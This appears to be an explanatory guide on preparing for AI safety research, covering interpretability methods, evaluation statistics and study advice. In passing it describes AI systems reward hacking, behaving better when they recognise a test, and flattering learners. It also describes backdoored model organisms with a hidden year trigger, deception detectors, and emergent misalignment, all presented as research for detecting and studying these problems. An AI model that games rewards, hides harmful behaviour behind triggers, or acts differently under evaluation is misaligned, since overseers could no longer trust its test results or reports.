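Researchers now see the result as less revolutionary. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites examples from 1989 and reproduces the effect with linear models. He argues that a very flexible model can predict well if training favours simple solutions among those that fit the data. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports this explanation by measuring how many parameters a network effectively uses on test data. On a set of small photographs, that number fell as networks grew past the threshold.

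Double descent also depends on how people train the model. OpenAI's summary of the 2019 experiments, *Deep double descent*, describes it as happening without early stopping or regularization (methods that discourage extreme solutions). In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that it therefore has little practical importance, and note that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

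The cause of double descent in deep networks is still partly unknown. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained image networks on completely random labels in ten classes, where the best possible test loss is log 10, or 2.30. Near the threshold, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.66 because they were confidently wrong. When the researchers sampled networks with a method that adds noise and favours small weights, then averaged their predictions, the loss was 2.30. This suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on one particular solution. But averaging alone may not remove the peak, since the loss still rose between two network sizes when they averaged 16 ordinary networks.

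Large models can still overfit, so it would also be a mistake to replace the U with a rule that they never do. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained image generators with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on photographs of faces. Without regularization, large models memorized the training images. Their test loss fell again after a peak, but it levelled off above its earlier minimum. Large models trained with early stopping did better than unregularized models of any size.

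Neither curve explains why larger language models predict text better. Under the 20-token rule, pretraining uses far more tokens than the model has parameters, so the model never gets close to fitting them all perfectly. Belkin and colleagues thought the U-shaped curve was more appropriate when data are this plentiful. With this much data, error falls as models grow because they are still too small to capture everything that could be learned from the data.

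Counting parameters doesn't help with fine-tuning either, because the result depends on what they are compared with. In Task B, 6,000 examples of 300 tokens make 1.8 million tokens, while LoRA at rank 16 may train 16.8 million parameters, which looks like more than enough to memorize the data. In the digit experiments, however, the threshold was the number of examples times the number of classes. If each token in the data counts as an example and each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary counts as a class, the same LoRA is about 5,000 times too small. The learner should instead compare the loss on training examples with the loss on held-out ones, and save several checkpoints.

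### One model per task, one score per model

Older exercises usually have students train a new network for each task. Fine-tuning a pretrained image network was already common when these courses were made, but students typically cared only about the new task. Unlike a digit classifier trained from scratch, a language model starts with thousands of behaviours from pretraining and post-training that further training can damage. In Task B, the learner has to check what happens to those the new data don't cover.

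Many of these courses also treated test accuracy as the final goal, but two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter for safety research. A model that has memorized the phrase "Harry Potter" and a model with an induction head both predict "Potter" after "Harry", so a test on ordinary novels might not distinguish them. Only the model with the induction head would succeed on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Similarly, accuracy on a standard set of requests may not show whether a model refuses a harmful request because of its content or because of one suspicious word.

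### Does the older material train better judgement?

The best argument for the older courses is that they teach judgement about learning systems that stays useful when architectures change. Their networks are small enough for a student to train dozens of them, break them deliberately and see what an overfitted or badly initialized model looks like. Someone with that experience will be suspicious of a result that depends on one training run, whatever the model.

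Recent safety papers support this in part. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found a run in which the model had learned most of the coding skill before any significant misalignment appeared. Early stopping, a remedy taught in the older courses, could have kept most of the skill without the misalignment in that run. Schreiber and Goldstein's objection to the eight selected test questions also resembles the old warning against using a test set to make choices. But the emergent misalignment studies also depend on chat formats, LoRA, sampled answers and judge models, which courses from 2015 to 2018 could hardly have taught, and on matched controls, which were not a standard part of those courses.

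Basic mathematics has lasted better than anything specific to image networks. Elhage and colleagues corrected a diagram because their software reordered a product of matrices when calculating its size. Reordering AB as BA leaves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) unchanged, but it can change the size. For example, if A's only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top right corner and B's is a 1 in the top left, AB is zero but BA is not. Testing the software on two small matrices like these would have exposed the bug.

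The argument also supports learning the topics more than it supports watching the old recordings. CS336 students remove parts of a transformer to see what each contributes, and Karpathy teaches activation statistics with a model that generates names, so learners can practise the same judgement on language models. The success of researchers who started with older courses does not prove the value of those courses, because these researchers have also had more years of practice. People who study generalization have a better reason to learn about convolutional networks. Both 2026 papers on double descent use them, partly because training many at different sizes takes relatively little compute.

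Someone who finished a good 2017 course understands gradients, training loops and validation, and could follow most of the training in Task B. They would still have to learn the libraries and how transformers, tokenizers and post-training work. For Task A, they would need to learn the transformer and get some practice with hooks, but they would already know the residual connection that makes the exercise possible.

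## What do all the general courses leave out?

General courses, old and new, teach students to train a network and measure how well it performs its task. Safety researchers also have to work out which part of a model produced an answer, how far to trust a percentage from a small test, and what else could explain a result. Very few general courses teach these skills, and few discuss how a capable model might mislead the people who train it.

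### Activation patching

In Task A, the learner adds a vector and the text changes. This shows that the vector affects the model, but not which parts of the model normally produce happy text. Activation patching tests individual parts by copying activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with a fact about landmarks:

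1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose the activations to test, such as one layer's feed-forward output.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the same activations with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
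6. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

If the two landmarks' names have different numbers of tokens, the positions won't line up, so it helps to check the tokenizer first. The choice of prompts also determines what the experiment tests. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence would show where the model represents the language, but might reveal nothing about landmarks.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the gap between the scores of the two answers. Suppose "Rome" leads by 4 on the Colosseum prompt and trails by 4 on the Louvre prompt. If a patch on the Colosseum prompt leaves "Rome" trailing by 2, it has moved the gap by 6 out of 8, or 75%. Probabilities are harder to compare. If these were the only two possible tokens, reducing the lead from 4 to 2 would lower the probability of "Rome" from 98% to 88%, but reducing it from 2 to 0 would lower it from 88% to 50%.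 The gap has a weakness too, because a patch that merely damages the model also moves the gap towards zero, so the learner should look at each score separately as well.

The result of copying activations between runs depends on the direction. Suppose a behaviour requires two attention heads, and the researcher has one prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that doesn't. Copying one head's corrupted activations into the working run breaks the behaviour, which shows that the head is necessary. Copying one head's good activations into the corrupted run restores nothing, because the other head is still wrong. If either head were enough, corrupting one would leave the behaviour intact and restoring one would bring it back. Real models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later parts of the model made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so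 a researcher who only copied corrupted activations into the working run would have measured about 30% of its real size.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

A linear probe can read information that the model never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds three values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle value affects the output. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first hidden value recovers i + j perfectly. But if a researcher replaces that value with a 17 from another run, the output is still 9.

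Something similar can happen in a transformer, where the residual stream may carry information that no later layer reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as parts of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how important that property was to the task. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in two models that handle both images and text. Intervening along the probe's direction had a clear effect in Chameleon-7B but no significant effect in BAGEL.

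A null result doesn't prove that the information is unused, since the model may have a second copy elsewhere. It is still much better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone.

Probes can also succeed when there is nothing to find. Task A has 64 prompts, and GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, so a linear probe can almost always separate the prompts perfectly, even if someone labels them "happy" and "sad" by tossing a coin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends training a second probe on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy. This comparison needs prompts that neither probe was trained on.

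### Error bars on evaluations

If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, so the score is 80% give or take 5.5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all the questions someone could have asked, and the interval describes how much the score would vary with a different sample.

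Now suppose a second model scores 84% on the same questions. If the researcher treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, and a gap of 4 points could easily be luck. But both models answered the same questions, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 158 | 2 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 30 |

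Each question scores 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 if the models agree, as they do on 188 questions. The mean is 8/200, or 4 points, as before. The variance is 12/200 − 0.04², or 0.0584, so the standard error is √(0.0584/200), which is 1.7 points. The interval now runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points and excludes zero. Pairing requires only keeping each model's answer to each question.

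Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the smallest significant difference between typical models on the programming test HumanEval. It was 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 with either one alone, and 2 to 4 with both. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because that changes what the test measures.

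Even with pairing, small tests can detect only large effects. In Miller's example, an evaluation needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

"Independent" is important here. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems in two ways. When every problem came from a different template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2. The standard correction divides the sample size by

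1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. In Task B, fifty answers to each of eight questions make 400 answers. If ρ were only 0.1, the divisor would be 5.9, and the 400 answers would be worth about 68 independent ones. A learner who wants to say something about unrelated questions in general should therefore write more questions before sampling more answers.

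Rare behaviours require a different formula. If none of 50 answers is misaligned, the usual standard error is zero, which would mean that the model is certainly safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, among others, for small samples. For 0 out of 50, it runs from 0% to 7.1%. SciPy, a standard Python library, can compute it in one line of code.

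All of these formulas assume that the scores are right. In Task B, the scores come from a judge model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. The remedy is for a person to score a random subset of the answers. Suppose the judge marks 12% of all answers as misaligned. Of 100 answers that a person also checked, the judge marks 13 as misaligned and the person marks 8. The judge's rate is about 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 7%, with extra uncertainty because 100 is a small sample. The learner should repeat this for the control, since the fine-tuned model's style may lead the judge to mark too many of its answers as misaligned without the same error occurring for the control.

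These habits are uncommon among professionals too. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Confounds, refutation and planted flaws

Machine learning courses teach students to compare a new method with a baseline. In safety experiments, it is harder to find the confounds, which are other differences between the groups being compared that could produce the same result. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception in language models. They suspected that the probes were responding to things that usually accompany truth. For example, a model that has learned to be honest is normally following instructions when it tells the truth.

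They therefore built a test that separates truth from obedience. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One response is "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and the other is "[11]", which is false but in the right format. A probe that prefers "[11]" is tracking obedience. Two other tests separated truth from how likely the response was and from what a role-played character believed. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test.

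Before running the experiment, a learner can look for this kind of problem by listing what else could explain the result they hope for. In Task A, the ratings might rise because the steered model repeats the word "happy", or because the judge gives higher ratings to text with exclamation marks. Removing both from the text before the judge rates it would test these explanations. If the ratings then fall back to their starting level, the happiness vector was much less interesting than it looked.

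Testing a detector is especially difficult because nobody knows for certain when an ordinary model is being deceptive. Researchers therefore train models, often called model organisms, to have a known flaw. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a hidden trigger. It behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. Like the vector in Task A, the detector was the difference between two averages, one from prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" when asked if it is doing something dangerous and one from prompts in which it answers "no". Given one triggered and one normal prompt, the detector scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. A monitor only has to detect the danger, so it doesn't matter here whether the model uses the detector's direction.

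The detector may not work on flaws that arise by themselves. The researchers who built it thought it worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups. A flaw that nobody planted could change the activations much less.

### Safety questions

General courses also leave out most of the questions that these methods are meant to answer.

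**Reward hacking.** Courses on reinforcement learning teach students to increase the reward. Safety researchers also check whether the model is getting better at the real task, which requires a second measure that is not used in training. Suppose a coding model's reward is the share of visible tests it passes. If that share rises from 40% to 90% while its score on hidden tests rises from 40% to 50%, most of the increase in reward does not reflect better coding.

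**Deception.** To show that a model lied, a researcher needs evidence of what it believed as well as what it said. Von Klinski and colleagues asked a model each question five times with no incentive to lie, and kept only the questions it answered correctly. Even then, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, and that it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as deception.

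Researchers can study oversight of hard-to-check work by using questions whose answers they know but the supervisor doesn't. They measure how often the supervisor accepts a wrong answer, and whether a particular kind of help, such as a second model's criticism, reduces that rate.

**Evaluation awareness.** A model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will be too reassuring.

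### A result that is easier to reproduce than to interpret

Several teams have trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones and treated the probes' success as a sign of evaluation awareness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) re-examines this evidence using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single GPU. The code is public, and anyone who has finished a general course could write most of it. The script records the activations at the last token of each prompt and fits a logistic regression to them, a method taught in the first weeks of Ng's programmes.

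The probe was trained on 1,076 benchmark questions and as many real user messages of similar length. It classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the user messages. A graduate of a general course might report from these results alone that the model detects when someone is testing it.

But benchmark questions also look different from user messages, since many are multiple-choice. Devbunova separated the two explanations by adding two groups of prompts: user messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and casual dialogue from a test dataset. The table gives the percentage of each group that the probe classified as a test.

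| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual dialogue from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting the format. An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), compared its probes with baselines using prompt length, special tokens and random directions, but these would not necessarily reveal a dependence on format.

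It is also too early to conclude from the last column that the model represents the difference between tests and ordinary use, and that a better training set reveals it. All the prompts from ordinary use came from one collection of chats, so the second probe may have learned to recognize that collection. One reason to suspect this is that, in Devbunova's results, both probes classified all 920 prompts from two sets of safety tests as ordinary use. A learner could check by leaving one dataset out of training and testing the probe on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use.

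Neither of Devbunova's probes shows that the model uses the information. To show that, a researcher would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model behaves differently, for instance by refusing fewer harmful requests. Devbunova claims only that the usual probes are poor evidence for evaluation awareness, not that it is absent.

### Exceptions

Some general courses cover part of this. CS224N has had a guest lecture on interpretability, CS336 has a lecture on evaluation as well as lectures on post-training, and DeepLearning.AI's longer course on fine-tuning covers reward hacking and red teaming.

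University courses on alignment go much further. UMass scheduled 24 lectures for its course in spring 2026, including one each on reward hacking, corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it), mechanistic interpretability, red teaming, deception and scalable oversight. Many others cover learning goals from human demonstrations and preferences. Before almost every class, students write a critique of the readings that names a weakness and suggests a follow-up, which is good practice in looking for other explanations. A project with a new idea and experimental results counts for 40% of the grade. The course strongly recommends taking graduate-level machine learning first, so it doesn't replace a general course. No lecture has statistics or experimental design as its title, and a single lecture on interpretability leaves little time to practise patching.

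For that, Heimersheim and Nanda send readers to ARENA's exercises, and Barez and colleagues have published notebooks that reproduce well-known findings. These safety-specific exercises let beginners practise on a model whose behaviour others have already explained, so they can check whether their interpretation is right as well as whether their code runs.

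## How much general machine learning should come before alignment work?

Learners need some general study before safety-specific exercises such as ARENA's, because they must already be able to follow the code. People in the field recommend anywhere from a few weeks to several years of general study.

### From one month to several years

In his 2025 advice on interpretability, Nanda tells newcomers to learn the bare minimum and move on after at most one full-time month, or about 200 working hours. He assumes they know basic Python and introductory machine learning. During the month, they write a simple transformer and learn to use activation patching, linear probes and sparse autoencoders on a model like GPT-2 Small. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects that last one to five days each. Nanda thinks academics in particular tend to read papers for months before they write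 any code.

Other advisers on empirical safety research suggest taking one or two deep learning classes, then doing many manageable projects with good collaborators or a mentor. They warn that it is easy to keep taking classes.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer thread, he wrote that spending three to six months learning machine learning on his own had been useful, although "a bit of a digression". He said he would probably recommend something similar to others, and also suggested a broader but shallower knowledge of algorithms, economics and learning theory.

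A study guide by the alignment researcher John Wentworth covers much more, including probability theory, dynamical systems and economics. Finishing it would normally take years. The case for such breadth is that alignment has few settled methods, so nobody can be sure which fields will matter.

Thomas Kwa takes the opposite view in the forum thread *Build knowledge base first or backchain*. After about a year of training himself, he recommended learning the obvious prerequisites (for him, linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms) and reading papers close to the intended research. Everything else could be learned "lazily, as it comes up". Kwa thinks people who follow Wentworth's guide start working on the problem too late. Suppose a researcher wants an AI agent to be conservative. The researcher has to decide what conservatism means and whether it is the right property before any theorem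 can help, and textbooks on dynamical systems give little practice in that.

In hours, the positions look like this:

| Advice | Study before research |
|---|---|
| Kwa | The obvious prerequisites, with no fixed total |
| Nanda | Up to 200 hours, after introductory machine learning |
| One or two classes | 100 to 300 hours, if each takes as long as CS224N |
| Christiano | 520 to 1,040 hours, if he meant full-time study at 40 hours a week |
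| Wentworth's guide | Probably thousands of hours |

Nanda's advice is closer than it appears to the advice to take one or two classes, because someone who needs a 100-hour class to reach Nanda's starting point could spend 300 hours in total before doing research.

### Why the advice differs

Part of the disagreement is about whether people can fill gaps in their knowledge during a project. Kwa assumes they can. In the same thread, CharlesRW argues that people who learn an idea inside a project may build their understanding on an unusual example and fail to recognize the idea elsewhere. For instance, someone who first meets KL divergence as a penalty in RLHF may think of it only as a way to keep a model near its starting point, and might not think to use it to measure how much a patched activation changes a model's predictions. CharlesRW would therefore study linear algebra and probability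 in their own right, but only make a note of most other topics and return to them when needed. Kwa also wants those two subjects first, so their practical advice is similar.

Gaps in a learner's knowledge do less harm when someone else can spot them. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor might notice in a minute that a learner's prompts have padding on the wrong side, a mistake the learner might never find alone. 80,000 Hours warns that many people find independent study hard because it offers less structure and mentorship. People without a mentor therefore have reason to prepare more thoroughly, especially in debugging and statistics, where mistakes often produce believable results.

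How much to learn first also depends on the kind of research. Nanda's month is meant to get people started on independent research. He thinks this is often enough for academic labs, but most industry labs expect much stronger engineering skills, because their researchers share a large codebase with hundreds of colleagues. Those skills take far longer to learn.

Theorists need more mathematics, but they also benefit from some experience with models. Christiano trained mainly as a theorist before he worked on machine learning at OpenAI, and he thinks this gave him a better sense of which assumptions are realistic. *AGI safety career advice* recommends that even theoretically minded newcomers work with models regularly. It argues that conceptual research by junior people should be assumed useless until it leads to code or a theorem. It also says newcomers can start quickly because deep learning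 is much shallower than people from physics and mathematics often realize.

The last disagreement is about whether a PhD takes too long. 80,000 Hours thinks transformative AI could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s, and a PhD takes four to six years, so someone who starts one in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. Some researchers advise people to skip the degree and work on the problem now. 80,000 Hours replies that a person's fit for a path usually matters more than the delay, and that students can do useful research during a PhD and leave if AI advances faster than expected. It sees practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda as the main benefit of a PhD, which is why the degree is almost the default for people who want to lead research.

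The argument for waiting is a good one for a well-supervised PhD, but it doesn't justify years of general courses, because someone who takes one online course after another doesn't produce research along the way as a doctoral student in a good group does.

### What programmes and employers ask for

ARENA formally requires only good Python and some university mathematics. But it has received far more applications than it has places for, and successful applicants may know much more than the minimum. It has also put its material online for people to work through at their own pace.

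MATS, a research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and its requirements depend on the mentor. For winter 2026, MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page, which describes a largely theoretical stream, listed only basic machine learning engineering, such as running experiments on small neural networks. Many applicants to Nanda's stream are new to interpretability and try a small project over a weekend. He reports that people with no background in the field can often publish at a top conference after a few months in the programme. However, he selects his scholars and supervises them closely, so their success doesn't show that a month of study would be enough for most people working alone.

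Employers test what candidates can do. According to 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's safety team once wrote that it would probably want to interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared its interests. A hiring manager at Anthropic would interview someone who could, within a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Nanda says interpretability teams look for evidence that is hard to fake, and that good public research is the best kind.

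Neither of the first two tests requires a certificate or a set number of courses. Both predate coding agents that could do much of this work, so an employer would now probably want the applicant to explain the code as well.

### Learners' records

In *ARENA learning experience*, one learner recorded 42.7 hours of self-study:

| Part of the curriculum | Hours |
|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 8.7 |
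| Transformers and interpretability | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.0 |
| Training at scale | 10.0 |

The five-week course in London would take 200 hours at 40 hours a week. The learner finished in about a fifth of that time by skipping many exercises, including some of the harder interpretability ones and three parts of the unit on backpropagation. ARENA has also changed its curriculum since then. The log is useful for planning, but it doesn't record what the learner could do afterwards.

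TARA, a 14-week part-time course in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays. Of the 15 graduates from 2025 whose careers it tracked, nine had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year (95% Wilson interval: 36% to 80%). Graduates who found work may have been more willing to answer the survey. The course accepts people who are already motivated and capable, and some of them would have found a position without it.

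No published study seems to compare people who prepared for different lengths of time. A simple randomized trial would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%. Until someone runs one, advice on how long to prepare depends on the experience of people who succeeded, because those who studied for years and gave up rarely write guides.

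### AI that writes the research code

Nanda wrote in September 2025 that his MATS scholars had improved strikingly between about September 2024 and March 2025, and he credited much of the change to better language models. He thinks it is a mistake not to make them a core part of coding. This is one supervisor's impression, and the applicants may have improved for other reasons. But the change had already started by 2023, when a MATS participant who hadn't studied computer science had GPT-4 write most of the code for their experiments and, according to a friend, did very well.

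People may want to skip most of the preparation if AI can write the code for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how such help affects learning. They recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They gave a randomly chosen half a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct solution if asked.

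All participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. In the other, they wrote a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. With 26 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the harm could be slight or very large. The widest gap was on debugging, the skill people most need when an AI system has written faulty code. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

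Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published the size of each group:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to debug or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
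| Generated code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The groups are also far too small to rank the six methods.

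The experiment has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as possible, which discourages stopping to understand the code. The participants were not beginners, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age probably matters more for the speed result than for the quiz result. GPT-4o could already solve both tasks, so a stronger model might save more time without teaching people any more about Trio.

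Other experiments on AI and learning have had mixed results, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam than students who had practiced without AI. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

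Fan notes that none of the studies randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves, so doing more of it may not have caused the better results, though the pattern fits the trial with hints. For now, a sensible rule is to ask AI for hints and explanations when learning something new, and to delegate code one could already check. CS336's ban on AI-written assignments follows similar reasoning.

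### What a person needs in order to check an AI's experiment

Shen and Tamkin divide coding skill into debugging, reading code, writing code and understanding concepts. They expect the details of writing code, such as remembering a function's syntax, to matter less as AI tools spread. The same seems true for safety experiments. A learner no longer needs to memorize PyTorch commands, but still needs to know what the code should do and what the results should look like.

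Suppose an assistant fine-tunes GPT-2 and reports that the loss fell from 10.9 to 5.2. The script probably failed to load the pretrained parameters, because an untrained GPT-2 starts near 10.8, while the published model usually starts between 3 and 4 on ordinary English text. Any conclusion about fine-tuning would then be wrong. Someone who knows what the loss measures can spot this problem without reading the code.

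Other mistakes are visible only in the code. An assistant that writes a transformer from scratch might produce these two lines:

```python
x = norm(x)
x = x + attention(x)
```

GPT-2's calculation is `x = x + attention(norm(x))`. The first version looks almost the same and its arrays have the same shapes, so the program runs and the loss falls. But it replaces the residual stream with its normalized copy at every layer. A vector of 768 entries with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has length √768, or about 27.7, so before any learned scaling, the stream returns to that length each time. A plot of the vector's length just before each addition would reveal the fault, but only to someone who knows that the stream should be a running sum.

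The learner also has to check the design of the experiment. Howard warns that when many models are tried, some will score well by luck, and this matters even more when each attempt takes almost no effort. An agent can easily try the happiness vector at 12 layers with ten values of α, 120 settings in total. The learner has to ask how many settings the agent tried, then test the best one on new prompts.

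These checks draw on the core topics worth reading straight through in a textbook, such as the loss, attention and sampling, plus enough statistics to tell a real effect from chance. Writing a training loop and a small transformer is still worthwhile, because it is hard to recognize mistakes in something you have never built. Nanda includes the transformer exercise in his one-month plan for beginners, although he doesn't mind if they need a lot of help from AI with the code.

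### What fits into 200 hours

The table compares the courses with Nanda's limit.

| Course | Hours | Share of 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Specialization | 94 | 47% |
| Deep Learning Specialization | 127 | 64% |
| Its first three courses only | 54 | 27% |
| fast.ai part 1, videos only | 12 | 6% |
| fast.ai part 2, videos only | Over 30 | Over 15% |
| Zero to Hero, with exercises | About 80 | 40% |
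| CS224N | 100–150 | 50–75% |
| Dive into Deep Learning, recommended pages | Just over 50 | About 25% |
| Hugging Face LLM Course | 72–96 | 36–48% |
| Its four most relevant chapters only | 24–32 | 12–16% |

Doing everything in the table once would take about 565 to 640 hours, roughly three times the limit, not counting any fast.ai exercises. CS231n would add much more, and CS336 alone could reach the limit.

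Someone who takes several courses would spend a lot of that time on repetition, since almost every course explains gradient descent and most explain attention. A second explanation can help someone who didn't follow the first, but a third rarely adds much.

Nanda's 200-hour limit also covers interpretability methods, research tools and some papers. If those took 80 hours, the remaining 120 would be enough for Zero to Hero and the relevant Hugging Face chapters, but not for both of Ng's specializations. A complete beginner could reasonably count the introductory course separately, because Nanda's limit assumes that knowledge. At ten hours a week, the 200 hours would take 20 weeks, so a part-time learner who needs an introduction first might take eight months to reach a first project. That is a strong reason to start a small project earlier.

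### When to stop studying

Finishing a course is a poor signal, because syllabuses cover what their teachers consider important and not what a particular experiment needs. Some better signs are:

- The next course's first few lectures contain almost nothing new.
- The learner can write out the steps of Task A and say which one is likely to cause trouble.
- They can explain activation patching and linear probes without serious errors.
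- Before running an experiment, they can say what result would prove them wrong.
- They have a question they want to answer, and the missing knowledge would take days to learn, not months.

A language model can check a learner's explanations, but its feedback may be too flattering. Nanda suggests giving the model a survey of the field to compare them against and telling it that somebody else wrote them. He also recommends spending at least an hour after each small project reviewing what worked, what failed and what to do differently. If the same gap in knowledge has caused trouble in two projects, a week of structured study on that topic is probably worthwhile.

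People who are still unsure can spend a weekend trying Task A. If they get stuck on arrays or on the structure of GPT-2, they will know what to study next, and if they finish it, they don't need another general course first.
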